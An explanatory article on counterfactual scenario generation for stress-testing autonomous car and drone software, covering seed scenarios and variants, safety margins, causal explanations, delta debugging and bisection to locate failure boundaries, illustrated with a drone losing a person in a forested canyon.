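# Counterfactual scenario generation for stress-testing autonomous vehicles and drones

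## Scenario tests and what happens after one fails

Counterfactual scenario generation is a method for testing the software that drives a car or flies a drone. Engineers start with a completed simulated test, usually one that ended in a failure or a near miss. They change one or a few specified details, keep the rest the same, and run the test again to see whether the outcome changes. For example, they might make the wind stronger, change a pedestrian's path, or make a sensor stop working a few seconds sooner.

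The original test is called the seed scenario, and each altered copy is a variant. The software being tested is the system under test, and the car or drone it controls is the ego vehicle. Developers already simulate on a very large scale. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated critic that examines the millions of miles its driverless taxis cover each week, along with tens of billions of simulated ones. The counterfactual method concerns a small part of this work, which is choosing what to run next after a test fails.

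### Why road and flight tests meet too little danger

Fatal crashes are rare per mile, which makes them a poor thing to wait for. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has probability $F$ of a fatal failure in any one mile, its chance of covering $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the true rate is below $F$, the fleet therefore needs

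$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

miles with no fatality at all. For 95 percent confidence that comes to 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent takes 8.8 billion miles, and the same fleet would need 400 years.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to the RAND figure. But it drove those miles in service, with members of the public in and around its cars, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release. Each new software version also raises the question again, because the earlier miles were driven using older versions.

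The same record shows how rare serious crashes are. Waymo's cars were in about one crash with serious injury or worse per 100 million miles, against its benchmark of about 21 per 100 million for human drivers on comparable streets. Ordinary crashes are scarce too. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, or one in roughly 780,000 miles, against 4.06 per million for human drivers. Engineers therefore have few failures to study, and fewer as the software improves. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap in recorded driving data, where drawing scenes directly from the data yields mostly uneventful traffic.

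With drones, the problem is more often that people are reluctant to fly the test. In *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*, Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed public incident records and found drones that had hit a construction crane in Kent, a goose in Sweden and a mountain in Colorado. Tests in extreme weather or very close to people are hard to carry out with a physical aircraft. A simulator can run them without risk, but the simulated aircraft may not fail the way a real one would.

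### What a scenario test contains

The usual terms come from work on road vehicles. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario is the development from one scene to the next. To turn a scenario into a test, an engineer has to specify a world, the ego vehicle's task, the other actors, any disturbances and faults, and a rule for judging the result.

Agrawal and colleagues ran a simulation test with most of these parts before flying four drones in a public search-and-rescue demonstration at a crowded beach in August 2022. The simulated world was a digital copy of that beach at midday under a clear sky. The task was to spend 20 minutes searching the water and dunes for a lost child. The disturbances were a 15 mph wind and light radio interference, with 15 positioning satellites in view. The test included no faults because the platform did not yet support fault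 injection, which means deliberately making a component fail or give false readings during a run, for instance by cutting the satellite signal in the tenth minute.

The oracle is the rule for judging a test's result. In most drone simulation of the time, a test passed if the person watching saw nothing wrong. For the beach scenario, the engineers instead wrote down properties that had to hold throughout the flight: no drone enters the no-fly zone over the beach area, none lands in water, and drift stays under 10 percent in winds of 23 mph or more. A single violation fails the test. The wind in this test is set at 15 mph, so the drift rule applies only in harsher versions, which the platform can generate by raising the wind.

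Six pieces of software recur in this work. Three are simulators, and the other three do the driving or flying:

- CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving.
- Gazebo is an open-source robot simulator that drone developers also use.
- AirSim is an open-source simulator for drones and cars, with detailed imagery and weather.
- PX4 is an open-source autopilot for drones.
- ArduPilot is another open-source autopilot, for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.
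- Autoware is open-source driving software for cars.

### Three levels of description

The same scenario can be written as a sentence, a set of ranges or a list of exact numbers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) gave these levels the names most of the field now uses. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car follows a truck on the right lane of a motorway in a curve". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle, and gives each one a range. It can also include conditions that relate the parameters to each other. For example, "follows" becomes the requirement that the truck is farther along the lane than the car. A concrete scenario picks one value from every range, and only this kind can be run.

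*SceML* (2021) presents a graphical language for writing scenarios and gives a simple example in which the ego vehicle turns right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses. The lane is 2.5 to 3.5 metres wide, the ego vehicle moves at 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second, and the bicycle moves at 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, such as a 3.0 metre lane and speeds of 1.3 and 1.0 metres per second. Stepping through the ranges in tenths gives 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios from only three parameters. Adding wind, light, a second cyclist and the timing of a fault produces too many scenarios to run them all.

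Menzel and colleagues note that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only when someone adds the expected behaviour, which the oracle then checks the result against. Later work added the abstract scenario, a level between verbal descriptions and parameter ranges. It states constraints in formal logic, and a program finds scenes that satisfy them. Variants of a failed test are mostly concrete scenarios. The seed is one point in the parameter space, and a variant is another point that differs from it in one or a few coordinates.

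### Closed loop and replay

A simulator can treat the rest of the world in two ways. The simpler is to replay a recording. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video, because the traffic moves but nothing the ego vehicle does affects it. Suppose that in the recording a van behind the ego vehicle slowed down because the ego vehicle did. If new software brakes harder, the van will still slow only as much as it did in the recording, and it may drive straight through the ego vehicle, a "collision" that isn't evidence about the software.

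In a closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle's actions change what it senses next, as when a swerve shifts the camera view and changes the distances. Waymo uses the term more strictly, for simulations in which the surrounding traffic also reacts. In an intermediate case, the ego vehicle moves freely but every other actor keeps to a fixed path. Ding and colleagues say fixed paths are less flexible than actors with their own behaviour model, but easier to control. That control is very useful for comparing a failed test with its variant, since a hiker who walks the same route in both runs cannot be the reason the results differ. But fixed paths would make a test of merging into dense traffic meaningless, because the outcome depends on who gives way.

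A simulator that rebuilds a street from recorded images also cannot show places the cameras never saw, so the picture breaks down once the ego vehicle strays far from the original route. Waymo (2026) says its World Model, a generative simulator, keeps the scene realistic even on a completely new route. The company uses it to test, for example, whether its car could safely have kept driving where it actually yielded. The model makes up the parts of the street missing from the recording, and these may or may not be plausible.

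Closed-loop testing also affects what "the scenario" refers to. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, observe that the 2018 definition of a concrete scenario left it unclear whether the term meant the starting conditions or the whole sequence of scenes that followed. They distinguish the specification, which is written before the run and consists of a starting scene and the models that will move the actors, from the record of the run, which contains a scene for every moment. In a closed loop, the engineer controls only the specification. Changing one number in it may alter hundreds of things in the record, because the ego vehicle responds to the change and the world responds to the ego vehicle.

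### Time to collision and clearance

A pass or fail result leaves out most of what happened in a run. Two cars can both pass even if one stopped with 20 metres to spare and the other with 20 centimetres. Engineers therefore also compute a safety margin, a number that measures how far the run was from failure.

The best known is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For one vehicle following another, Ding and colleagues write it as

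$$TTC = \frac{x_L - x_F - l_L}{v_F - v_L}$$

where $x_L$ and $x_F$ are the positions of the leader and the follower, $l_L$ is the leader's length, and $v_L$ and $v_F$ are their speeds. Take a car doing 25 metres per second behind a truck doing 15, with 30 metres between the car's front bumper and the truck's rear. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. It changes from moment to moment, and the figure that usually matters is the lowest value in the run.

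The formula assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, and it applies only while the follower is faster. A car two metres behind a truck at the same speed has no defined time to collision, though few people would call it safe. Smallest clearance covers that case. It is the shortest distance, over the whole run, between the ego vehicle and anything it must not touch. It suits drones well because their obstacles, often branches, walls and other drones, can be in any direction. In a rehearsal for flights at an active airbase, Agrawal and colleagues required 10 metres of lateral separation between drones. A run in which the smallest lateral distance between two drones was 12 metres would have passed that rule with a margin of 2 metres.

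Clearance is also an incomplete measure because it ignores speed. Neither number reflects failures that involve no contact, such as when a search drone flies safely but loses the person it was looking for.

### A drone in a canyon

That failure is the running example from here on. It comes from *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026), a design for a testing system that proposes its own follow-up tests. A drone on a search-and-rescue mission is tracking a missing person in a forested canyon. It loses them near dense foliage, during a gust and a satellite positioning outage. The paper gives no numbers, so every value in this table is invented for illustration.

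| Part of the test | Invented value in the seed scenario |
|---|---|
| World | A canyon 60 m wide, with an open creek bed in the middle and tall pines along the left wall |
| Task | Keep a walking person in the camera's view from 15 m above the ground |
| Target's route | Up the creek bed at 1.2 m/s, then left under the pines at 90 s |
| Wind | A steady 4 m/s, with a gust towards the left wall that peaks at 10 m/s and lasts from 95 s to 101 s |
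| Satellite positioning | Drops out at 92 s and returns at 112 s |
| Oracle | Fail if the person is out of view for more than 10 s at a stretch, or if clearance falls below 1.5 m |
| Result | The person leaves the camera's view at 97 s and the drone never finds them again; smallest clearance is 1.8 m, from a branch, at 100 s |

The gust is close to the 23 mph (10.3 m/s) given in a sample requirement from the 2023 drone-testing paper. That paper also gives satellite positioning accuracy as about 2 metres when 15 or more satellites are in view, so a clearance of 1.8 metres is within the normal error. The test fails on the first half of the oracle and comes within 0.3 metres of failing on the second.

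Three things went wrong within five seconds of each other, and the record alone does not show which of them mattered. AutonomyLens suggests three kinds of follow-up, which an engineer would use for different purposes: a stronger gust, a different path for the target, and an earlier sensor fault.

Suppose the stronger gust peaks at 13 m/s, with everything else as before. The drone lost the person at 10 m/s and will very probably lose them again, so checking tracking again is hardly worth the computing time. The engineer should look at clearance instead, to find out how much more wind it takes before the drone hits a tree as well as losing the person. That point lies on the failure boundary, the settings at which an outcome changes from safe to unsafe. A weaker gust would be a better test of whether the gust caused the tracking failure.

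In the test with the different path, the person stays on the open creek bed instead of turning under the pines, and the gust and the positioning loss come at the same moments as before. If the drone now keeps the person in view, the foliage played a part in the earlier failure, and the engineer has reason to examine how the tracking software performs when leaves hide its target. If the drone still loses the person, the engineer looks instead at how it holds its position and aims its camera in wind without satellite positioning.

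The earlier fault tests the effect of timing by moving the loss of positioning from 92 to 87 seconds and its return from 112 to 107, so the outage still lasts 20 seconds. At 87 seconds, the person is still in the open and the air is steady. The software has eight seconds to settle into flying without satellites before the gust arrives, compared with three in the seed scenario, so this may be an easier test. If the drone passes, the likely weak point is the switch to flying without satellites, and the engineer can examine those three seconds in the seed scenario's log.

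## What makes a variant counterfactual

In the canyon, the engineer can blame the foliage for the lost person only if the person's route was the one thing that differed between the two runs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out a procedure for "what if" questions that meets this condition, and it carries over to simulation almost unchanged:

1. Abduction: recover from the record the conditions under which the run took place.
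2. Action: set the chosen element to its new value and leave every other condition alone.
3. Prediction: run the world forward from there and read off the outcome.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) applies abduction, action and prediction to a space robot that navigates by camera. The abduction step relies on software that estimates the robot's motion, because nobody can read a real robot's true state. The action is a supposed fault, such as sensor damage, and the prediction is how the robot's self-checks would then turn out, such as how many landmarks it would detect in an image. Abduction is easier in a simulated test because the engineer wrote down most of the conditions before the run.

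Pearl writes the action step as $do(X = x)$, which means setting $X$ to $x$ regardless of what would normally determine it. This differs from selecting past runs in which $X$ happened to equal $x$. Suppose the engineer searches an archive for flights with no satellite outage and finds that the drone rarely lost track of anyone. Outages are common in deep canyons, so most of those flights probably took place over open ground, where there were no trees to hide the person. Forcing the outage off in this canyon doesn't remove the pines, which could still hide the person.

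The outcome $Y$ of a run depends on the system under test $s$, the elements of the scenario $e_1$ to $e_n$, and the random draws $u$ that the simulator makes along the way:

$$Y = f(s, e_1, \ldots, e_n, u)$$

A counterfactual variant changes one or a few stated elements and keeps $s$, $u$ and the remaining elements as they were.

### What to hold fixed and what to leave free

For the variant in which the person stays on the creek bed, the division looks like this:

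| Status | Parts of the test |
|---|---|
| Changed | The person's route after 90 s |
| Held fixed | The canyon and its trees, the person's walking speed, the wind and the gust, the times of the satellite outage, the drone's software and starting state, the random seeds, the oracle |
| Free to react | The drone's path, the direction of its camera, the images it receives, its estimate of where the person is, its clearance from the trees |

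The variant needs a closed loop because of the last row. Camera images replayed from the seed scenario would still show the person turning under the pines.

Some elements can reasonably be described in two ways, and the engineer must choose which description to hold fixed across runs. If the simulator triggers the gust at a set time, the gust hits the drone in both runs. If the simulator places the gust in a patch of air beside the left wall, a drone that follows the person up the creek may miss it, and the variant has then removed the gust along with the foliage. The same choice comes up with people and traffic that react. If the person in the test walks towards any drone they can see, the engineer should hold that rule fixed, since the person's steps will depend on where the drone goes.

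A simulator generates sensor noise and turbulence from a random seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence of random draws (and is unrelated to the seed scenario). Reusing that number may not be enough to keep the turbulence the same in the variant. If all parts of the simulator draw from one sequence and the drone in the variant takes one extra sensor reading, every later draw shifts by one place, including the draws for turbulence. Giving the wind, the sensors and the actors separate sequences avoids this.

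Fixing the random seed does not remove all variation, though. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists other sources, including the order in which a computer schedules events, the time it takes to process an image, and delays in messages between programs. The engineer should therefore rerun the seed scenario unchanged before trying any variant. If the drone loses the person in 27 of 30 unchanged reruns and in 3 of 30 runs of the variant, the route clearly matters, but the engineer can claim only that it changes the probability of failure. If the unchanged scenario fails only half the time, one passing run of the variant does not show that the change made a difference.

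Some features of a test are hard to change alone. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) study a simulated car on a track with round obstacles. They distinguish elements, which an engineer can add or remove one at a time, from parameters, such as the track's shape, which affect the whole test. Each obstacle's position is relative to the track, so bending the track moves all of them. They hold the parameters constant and look for causes only among the elements. The canyon's width is a parameter. Narrowing it from 60 to 40 metres would also bring the pines closer to the creek and leave the drone less room to drift, and any of these changes could produce a different result.

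### Tests that resemble counterfactual variants

A fresh random scenario, with a new canyon, person and weather, helps to estimate how often the drone fails, but it cannot show why the drone failed in the seed scenario. Random mutation starts from the seed scenario and changes randomly chosen elements. The result can meet the definition of a counterfactual if the tool records its changes and holds everything else fixed. But if the tool changes six elements together, the engineer cannot tell which of them affected the outcome.

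An adversarial scenario is designed to cause a crash. A generator built only for that purpose could make a van swerve into the ego vehicle from half a metre away, but no driver could avoid that crash, so it would be useless as evidence about the software. With a counterfactual variant, a pass is as informative as a failure. Engineers can combine the two approaches by searching for small, dangerous changes, as long as they keep the seed scenario for comparison.

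A variant can also keep the world and replace the driver, which changes $s$ in the formula instead of an element. The best-known example is Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), which covers 72 fatal crashes on public roads in Waymo's operating area near Phoenix. Waymo reconstructed each crash and replaced a human driver with its own software. Many of the crashes involved two vehicles, so it ran separate simulations for the initiator, whose actions led to the crash, and the responder, which had to react, for a total of 91 simulations. No crash happened in the 52 simulations where the software drove the initiator. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software prevented 82 percent of crashes as the responder. It avoided or made less severe every crash except those in which another vehicle struck it from behind.

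The perfect score for initiators is not very surprising, because a car that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start a crash that began with speeding or running a light. The responder role is a harder test, but a different driver may reach the junction at a different moment and never meet the other vehicle. Waymo's follow-up study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, addresses this problem when it compares the software with a model of an attentive human driver. The human model copies the Waymo car's behaviour until the conflict starts, so the comparison covers only what each driver does next. This is a counterfactual test in the strict sense, in which only the driver changes, and it can show whether a better driver would have avoided a crash. To find out what in the car's surroundings triggered a failure, an engineer has to keep the same driver and change the surroundings.

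### Sufficient and necessary sets

The simplest causal test is to remove one thing and see whether the failure goes away. The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea its modern form, in which A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. The test fails when another cause would have produced the same result. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match would have been enough to burn it. If one match is removed, the forest still burns, so by this test neither arsonist caused the fire.

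Actual causality is a formal theory for such cases. It concerns particular past events ("did this gust make the drone lose this person?") rather than general tendencies ("do gusts make drones lose people?"). Elimelech and colleagues applied it to failures of autonomous machines in June 2026. That October, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues distinguished two kinds of explanation based on the theory in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026).

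A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of elements that reproduces the original crash when the engineer adds it to an empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the full track prevents that crash. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would have the same effect. One crash can have several explanations of each kind.

In an example from Yaacov and colleagues, a neural network steers a car along a track, and the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash without the others, and no smaller subset of them is, so {3, 5, 6} is a sufficient explanation. The car still crashes if the engineer removes only obstacle 3 from the full track, because obstacle 1 can play the same role and {1, 5, 6} is also sufficient. Removing both obstacles 1 and 3 does change the outcome, so {1, 3} is a necessary explanation, even though those two obstacles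 could not cause the crash alone. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent this crash, but that explains little because obstacle 6 is what the car hits.

Removing obstacle 5 would not necessarily prevent the crash too, even though 5 belongs to both sufficient sets. The obstacles' effects don't simply add up, because removing one changes the car's path past the others, and the new path may lead to the same crash. Finding out requires running the scenario without obstacle 5.

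The two kinds of explanation have different uses. An engineer can generate more examples of a rare failure by holding 3, 5 and 6 fixed and varying the rest, or look at 1 and 3 to find out what would have prevented the failure.

Finding these sets takes many runs, because 19 obstacles have 524,288 subsets. Yaacov and colleagues shorten the search by estimating each obstacle's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 therefore score one half each. The algorithm makes these estimates from 50 trial runs, each with a random group of obstacles removed. It then removes obstacles, highest score first, until the outcome changes, and puts back any whose removal made no difference. On one track with 18 obstacles, this cut the search from 301 runs to 76. On a curved road in MetaDrive, a more realistic driving simulator,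 it cut the search only from 340 runs to 324.

### How well the causal search finds a passing twin

Yaacov and colleagues then compared three methods for starting from a crash and finding a similar test that the car passes. Their own method first finds the necessary explanations, then moves only those obstacles. The second is DeCaF, which Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul built for control systems modelled in the engineering tool Simulink (*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, 2026). DeCaF learns from earlier passing and failing runs to predict which inputs will pass, then searches for one close to the failure. The third makes random changes to the crash scenario and keeps the closest version in which the car doesn't crash.

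In LiteRacer, a simple track simulator, random search and the causal method succeeded every time, while DeCaF missed some cases. In MetaDrive, with 200 runs per crash on a straight road, the causal method found a valid twin in 80 percent of cases, random search in 44 percent and DeCaF in 36 percent, averaged over tests with 15 to 19 obstacles. On a curve, the figures were 89, 80 and 68 percent.

Random search's perfect score in LiteRacer means that almost any rearrangement of the obstacles prevented those crashes. Passing twins are therefore easy to find, and what matters is how little they differ from the crash. An engineer can see where to look if a twin moves only two obstacles slightly, whereas a twin that moves every obstacle shows only that the crash was avoidable. The causal method produced the closest twins in all but one of the settings tested. On a short, narrow, winding track with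 15 obstacles, their average distance from the original was 0.25, compared with 0.38 for DeCaF and 0.58 for random search. The causal method also took about as long as random search, while DeCaF was slower.

The team that designed the causal method also ran the comparison, and it tested DeCaF well outside the Simulink models DeCaF was built for. The results are direct evidence that counterfactual search works on a simulated car among stationary obstacles, but the experiments did not test the harder case of a drone following a moving person in wind.

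### Delta debugging

Programmers have an older way to find a sufficient set. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed delta debugging to shrink an input that crashes a program. Suppose a flight contains eight events, and the failure needs only events 3 and 7. The method goes as follows:

1. Split the events into halves and run each half alone. Events 1 to 4 pass, and so do 5 to 8, because each half lacks one of the two events that matter.
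2. Split into quarters. No pair fails alone, so try leaving out one pair at a time. Without events 1 and 2 the test still fails, so drop them for good. Events 5 and 6 can go in the same way.
3. Split what remains, events 3, 4, 7 and 8, into single events and leave out one at a time. The test still fails without 4, and then without 8.
4. Stop at events 3 and 7, because removing either one makes the failure disappear.

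The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single element stops the failure from recurring. This is slightly weaker than a sufficient explanation, in which no smaller subset would reproduce the failure, because a 1-minimal set might still contain two events that the engineer could remove together but not separately.

Engineers usually shorten a vehicle's route by cutting the run-up to the failure. Valle and colleagues illustrate this with a small wheeled rover that leaves its track at waypoint 17 of 20. The engineer first removes everything after 17, then starts the rover halfway along, at waypoint 9, and it still leaves the track. It leaves the track again when started from 13, stays on from 15, and leaves it from 14, so the shortened test covers waypoints 14 to 17. The same procedure could cut the canyon flight down to its last few seconds. But starting the drone at 90 seconds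 would require restoring its speed, its position and the information its software had gathered about the person by then, because without that information the tracker might lose the person for a different reason.

All of this assumes that one run is enough to tell whether a test fails. Valle and colleagues adapted the method for machines whose runs vary. They run the original test 30 times, group the failures by similarity and take the largest group as the target. They then run each shortened candidate 30 times as well. A candidate passes if the odds of the target failure in the original are at most 1.68 times the odds in the candidate, and a statistical test finds no difference in measured details of the failure. Because 30 runs per candidate takes a long time, a faster version screens most candidates with a single run, uses the full check only on promising ones, and backtracks if one fails.

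They tried this on an industrial system that assigns lifts to passengers, on the rover, and on a robot arm under the control of an AI model. With 30 repetitions, the version of the method that also makes use of natural pauses, such as moments when every lift is standing still, gave these averages:

| System | Cut in the time needed to reach the failure | How often the shortened test reproduced it |
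|---|---|---|
| Lifts, six tests | 83 to 96% | 95 to 100% |
| Rover, three circuits | 60 to 84% | 93 to 100% |
| Robot arm, three long tasks | 93% | 75 to 99% |

Using fewer repetitions saved time but could make the resulting tests less reliable. On one rover circuit, tests from a search with 10 repetitions reproduced the failure only 56 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for tests from a search with 30.

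Surprisingly, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals did. Valle and colleagues suggest that a long run leaves more time for random variation to divert the machine before it reaches the situation that causes the failure. That is plausible, but part of the increase may come from the first check, which can reject a candidate for failing too rarely but not for failing too often. Either way, a test that fails more reliably is a better seed scenario, because the engineer needs fewer runs to tell whether a change made a difference. None of the three systems was a road car or a drone, though the rover is the most similar.

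### An accident-free twin of a crash

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for finding out why driving software caused a crash or braked for no good reason. The tool replays the accident in a simulator and looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it, leaving the software and the rest of the scene as they were. It can change the speed, position, angle, colour or model of a vehicle, switch a traffic light, or remove a building. Delta debugging instead removes parts of a test until only those needed to reproduce the failure are left.

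A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far, carries out the search. The result must be free of accidents. Among such results, the algorithm favours changes that are few and small, that leave everyone's path close to the original, and that involve objects near the car and in front of it. The formal definition also limits how much the run-up may differ:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-\delta} \lVert A(t) - A'(t) \rVert < \epsilon$$

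Here $A(t)$ is the state of all the moving actors in the accident at time $t$, and $A'(t)$ is their state in the twin. The accident happens at time $d$, $\delta$ is a short period just before it, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Without such a limit, the search could prevent any accident by parking every vehicle, which would not explain why the accident happened.

Small changes to a scenario can help explain a failure. In one accident, Baidu's driving software, Apollo, hit a car moving at 0.98 metres per second. ROCAS found that the collision would not have happened if the other car had been moving at 1.2 metres per second. A second search kept the original scene and changed Apollo's settings instead. It identified the threshold below which Apollo treats an object as stationary, which was set to 0.99 metres per second. Lowering it to 0.5 also prevented the collision. In another case, Apollo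 did not drive between two stopped vehicles, but moving one of them by 5 centimetres let it through.

Comparing the accident with its twin also narrows the search for the faulty setting. ROCAS uses the messages passed between parts of the software to find the part where the two runs first diverge, which cuts the number of settings to consider by about 86 percent on average. Without this step, a search through all of Apollo's 1,114 settings found nothing in 12 hours.

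Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, involving Apollo and a research system called LAV. ROCAS identified an object that triggered the accident in every type, and a responsible setting in ten. In the other two, the software lacked a feature that no setting could supply, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side. The cases came from earlier studies that had already established the causes, so the answers could be checked, but the test included few accidents with unknown causes.

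A change that prevents an accident is not always a good repair. LAV once stopped suddenly because it responded to the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the software's threshold for braking from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that setting might also drive through red lights that apply to it. Feng and colleagues ran 200 slightly altered versions of the original tests and found that the software completed more missions with the new settings than with the old ones. But small alterations of the same scenes are unlikely to reveal this danger, and they acknowledge that a person still has to work out why a setting mattered.

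ROCAS tries to minimise the size of a change. The theory of actual causality originally did not consider size, since an obstacle was either there or not. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) adds a distance to the definition of a cause, so that nudging an obstacle counts as a smaller change than moving it across the track. This distance is easy to define for positions on a track. In the canyon, the engineer would have to decide how many seconds of delay in the outage count as the same size of change as weakening the gust by 1 metre per second, and the choice could alter which change is smallest.

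### Two causes that matter only together

The canyon drone can fall into the arsonists' trap. Imagine that the engineer gets these results after switching elements off:

| Person goes under the pines | Gust | Satellite outage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Lost (the seed scenario) |
| Yes | No | Yes | Lost |
| Yes | Yes | No | Lost |
| Yes | No | No | Kept in view |
| No | Yes | Yes | Kept in view |

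An engineer who removed one thing at a time would run only the second, third and fifth tests, and would blame the pines and wrongly conclude that the gust and the outage were harmless. The fourth test shows that, under the trees, either the gust or the outage alone is enough to make the flight fail. The gust and the outage together form one necessary explanation, and the pines alone form another. Fixing how the software handles gusts would not have saved this flight, because the outage would still have made it fail.

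The reverse can happen when the seed scenario is a near miss. A stronger gust or an earlier outage may be harmless alone, but together they crash the drone. Changing one element at a time will never find that failure. Ten elements make 45 pairs, which is few enough to test, but 120 triples, and each element may have many possible values. A variant that changes two elements can still be counterfactual, as long as the engineer also runs each change alone. Otherwise the engineer can't tell whether the failure required both changes or only one.

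### A change that swaps one failure for another

Suppose that, in a different version of the canyon scenario, a satellite outage makes the drone lose the person, which keeps it out of the trees. Without the outage, the drone keeps the person in view, follows them under the pines and hits a branch. The outage changes how the drone fails, but the seed scenario and the variant both count as failures, so an engineer who compares only the verdicts will conclude that the outage made no difference.

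Elimelech and colleagues had the same problem on their obstacle track. Without the second obstacle, the car still crashed, but somewhere else. They therefore compare types of failure, and for their car the type depends on which obstacle it hits. Comparing whole trajectories would be too strict, because the slightest change in the scene alters the trajectory, so no two runs would count as the same failure.

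Under the definition of necessary explanations that Yaacov and colleagues use, removing a set of obstacles changes the outcome if the car no longer fails in the same way. A car that misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 4 meets that condition. The removed obstacles correctly explain the first crash, but a method for preventing crashes must also require that the car reaches the end of the track. ROCAS applies this kind of requirement by accepting only runs with no accident.

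The engineer decides how finely to divide failures into types. If the drone loses the person under the pines at 97 seconds in one run and at 96.8 seconds in another, the two should count as one failure. A drone that gets through the pines and then loses the person behind a boulder at 140 seconds fails the same half of the oracle, but the engineer should treat that as a new failure and look for its causes separately.

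## The boundary of safe behaviour and how to locate it

Once the engineer has settled what counts as the same failure, they can find out how much the conditions must change before it disappears. In the canyon scenario, the drone lost the person with the gust at 10 m/s. Suppose it keeps them in view when the engineer removes the gust, leaving only the steady wind of 4 m/s. The failure boundary for gust speed is the value between 4 and 10 m/s at which the outcome changes, with everything else as in the seed scenario. This boundary is more useful than the original failure because the engineer can compare it with a weather forecast. A drone that loses people only when gusts reach 9.8 m/s can fly on most days, unlike one that loses them at 5 m/s.

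### Which way to move from a failed test

The drone will usually also fail a harsher version of a test it has failed, such as the 13 m/s gust, and that result doesn't narrow the range of 4 to 10 m/s where the boundary could be. To narrow it, the engineer has to ease the conditions until the drone passes. After a pass, the engineer has to make the conditions harsher, and a near miss is the best place to start because the boundary is probably close.

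The canyon scenario calls for both, with weaker gusts to find the tracking boundary and stronger ones to find the clearance boundary.

A harsher version of a failed test can still be worth running if it might expose a new failure mechanism. At 13 m/s, for example, the autopilot might abandon the mission and land. The drone would still lose the person, but the cause would be the rule for abandoning the mission rather than the camera or tracker. Repairing the tracker would therefore not help. Both runs would count as failures, so the engineer would have to compare the logs to notice the different cause.

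### Bisection on gust speed

With one passing value and one failing value, the simplest search is bisection: test the midpoint, keep the half of the range whose ends disagree, and repeat. These results are invented:

| Run | Gust peak (m/s) | Result | Boundary now lies between (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | Kept in view | 7.00 and 10.00 |
| 2 | 8.50 | Lost | 7.00 and 8.50 |
| 3 | 7.75 | Kept in view | 7.75 and 8.50 |
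| 4 | 8.13 | Lost | 7.75 and 8.13 |
| 5 | 7.94 | Kept in view | 7.94 and 8.13 |
| 6 | 8.03 | Lost | 7.94 and 8.03 |

Each run halves the range, so $n$ runs shrink a range of width $w$ to $w/2^n$. Here six runs cut a range of 6 m/s to less than 0.1 m/s. Stepping through it in increments of 0.1 m/s could have taken 59 runs.

Measuring the safety margin can speed up the search for the boundary. If the smallest clearance is 1.8 metres at 10 m/s and 1.3 metres at 13 m/s, a straight line between the two results reaches the 1.5 metre limit at 11.8 m/s, which is a better next guess than the midpoint of 11.5 m/s. Surrogate models, which predict a simulation's result with little computation, extend this idea to many factors.

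### More than one factor

A gust-speed boundary of 8 m/s holds only for this canyon, this route and a 20-second satellite outage. With a 10-second outage, the drone might cope with gusts up to 9 m/s. If the engineer plots gust speed against outage length, the boundary becomes a curve, and adding a third factor, such as walking speed, makes it a surface. The number of runs grows quickly if the engineer traces the boundary one point at a time. At six runs per point, 10 outage lengths take 60 runs, and repeating those for each of 10 walking speeds takes 600.

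The engineer may not need the whole surface. The searches for a passing twin described earlier produce a safe scenario close to the failure, and bisection then works along the line between the two, changing all the differing elements in proportion. The scenarios in between have to make sense, though, and some may not, because a route halfway between one up the creek bed and one under the pines may be blocked by a boulder.

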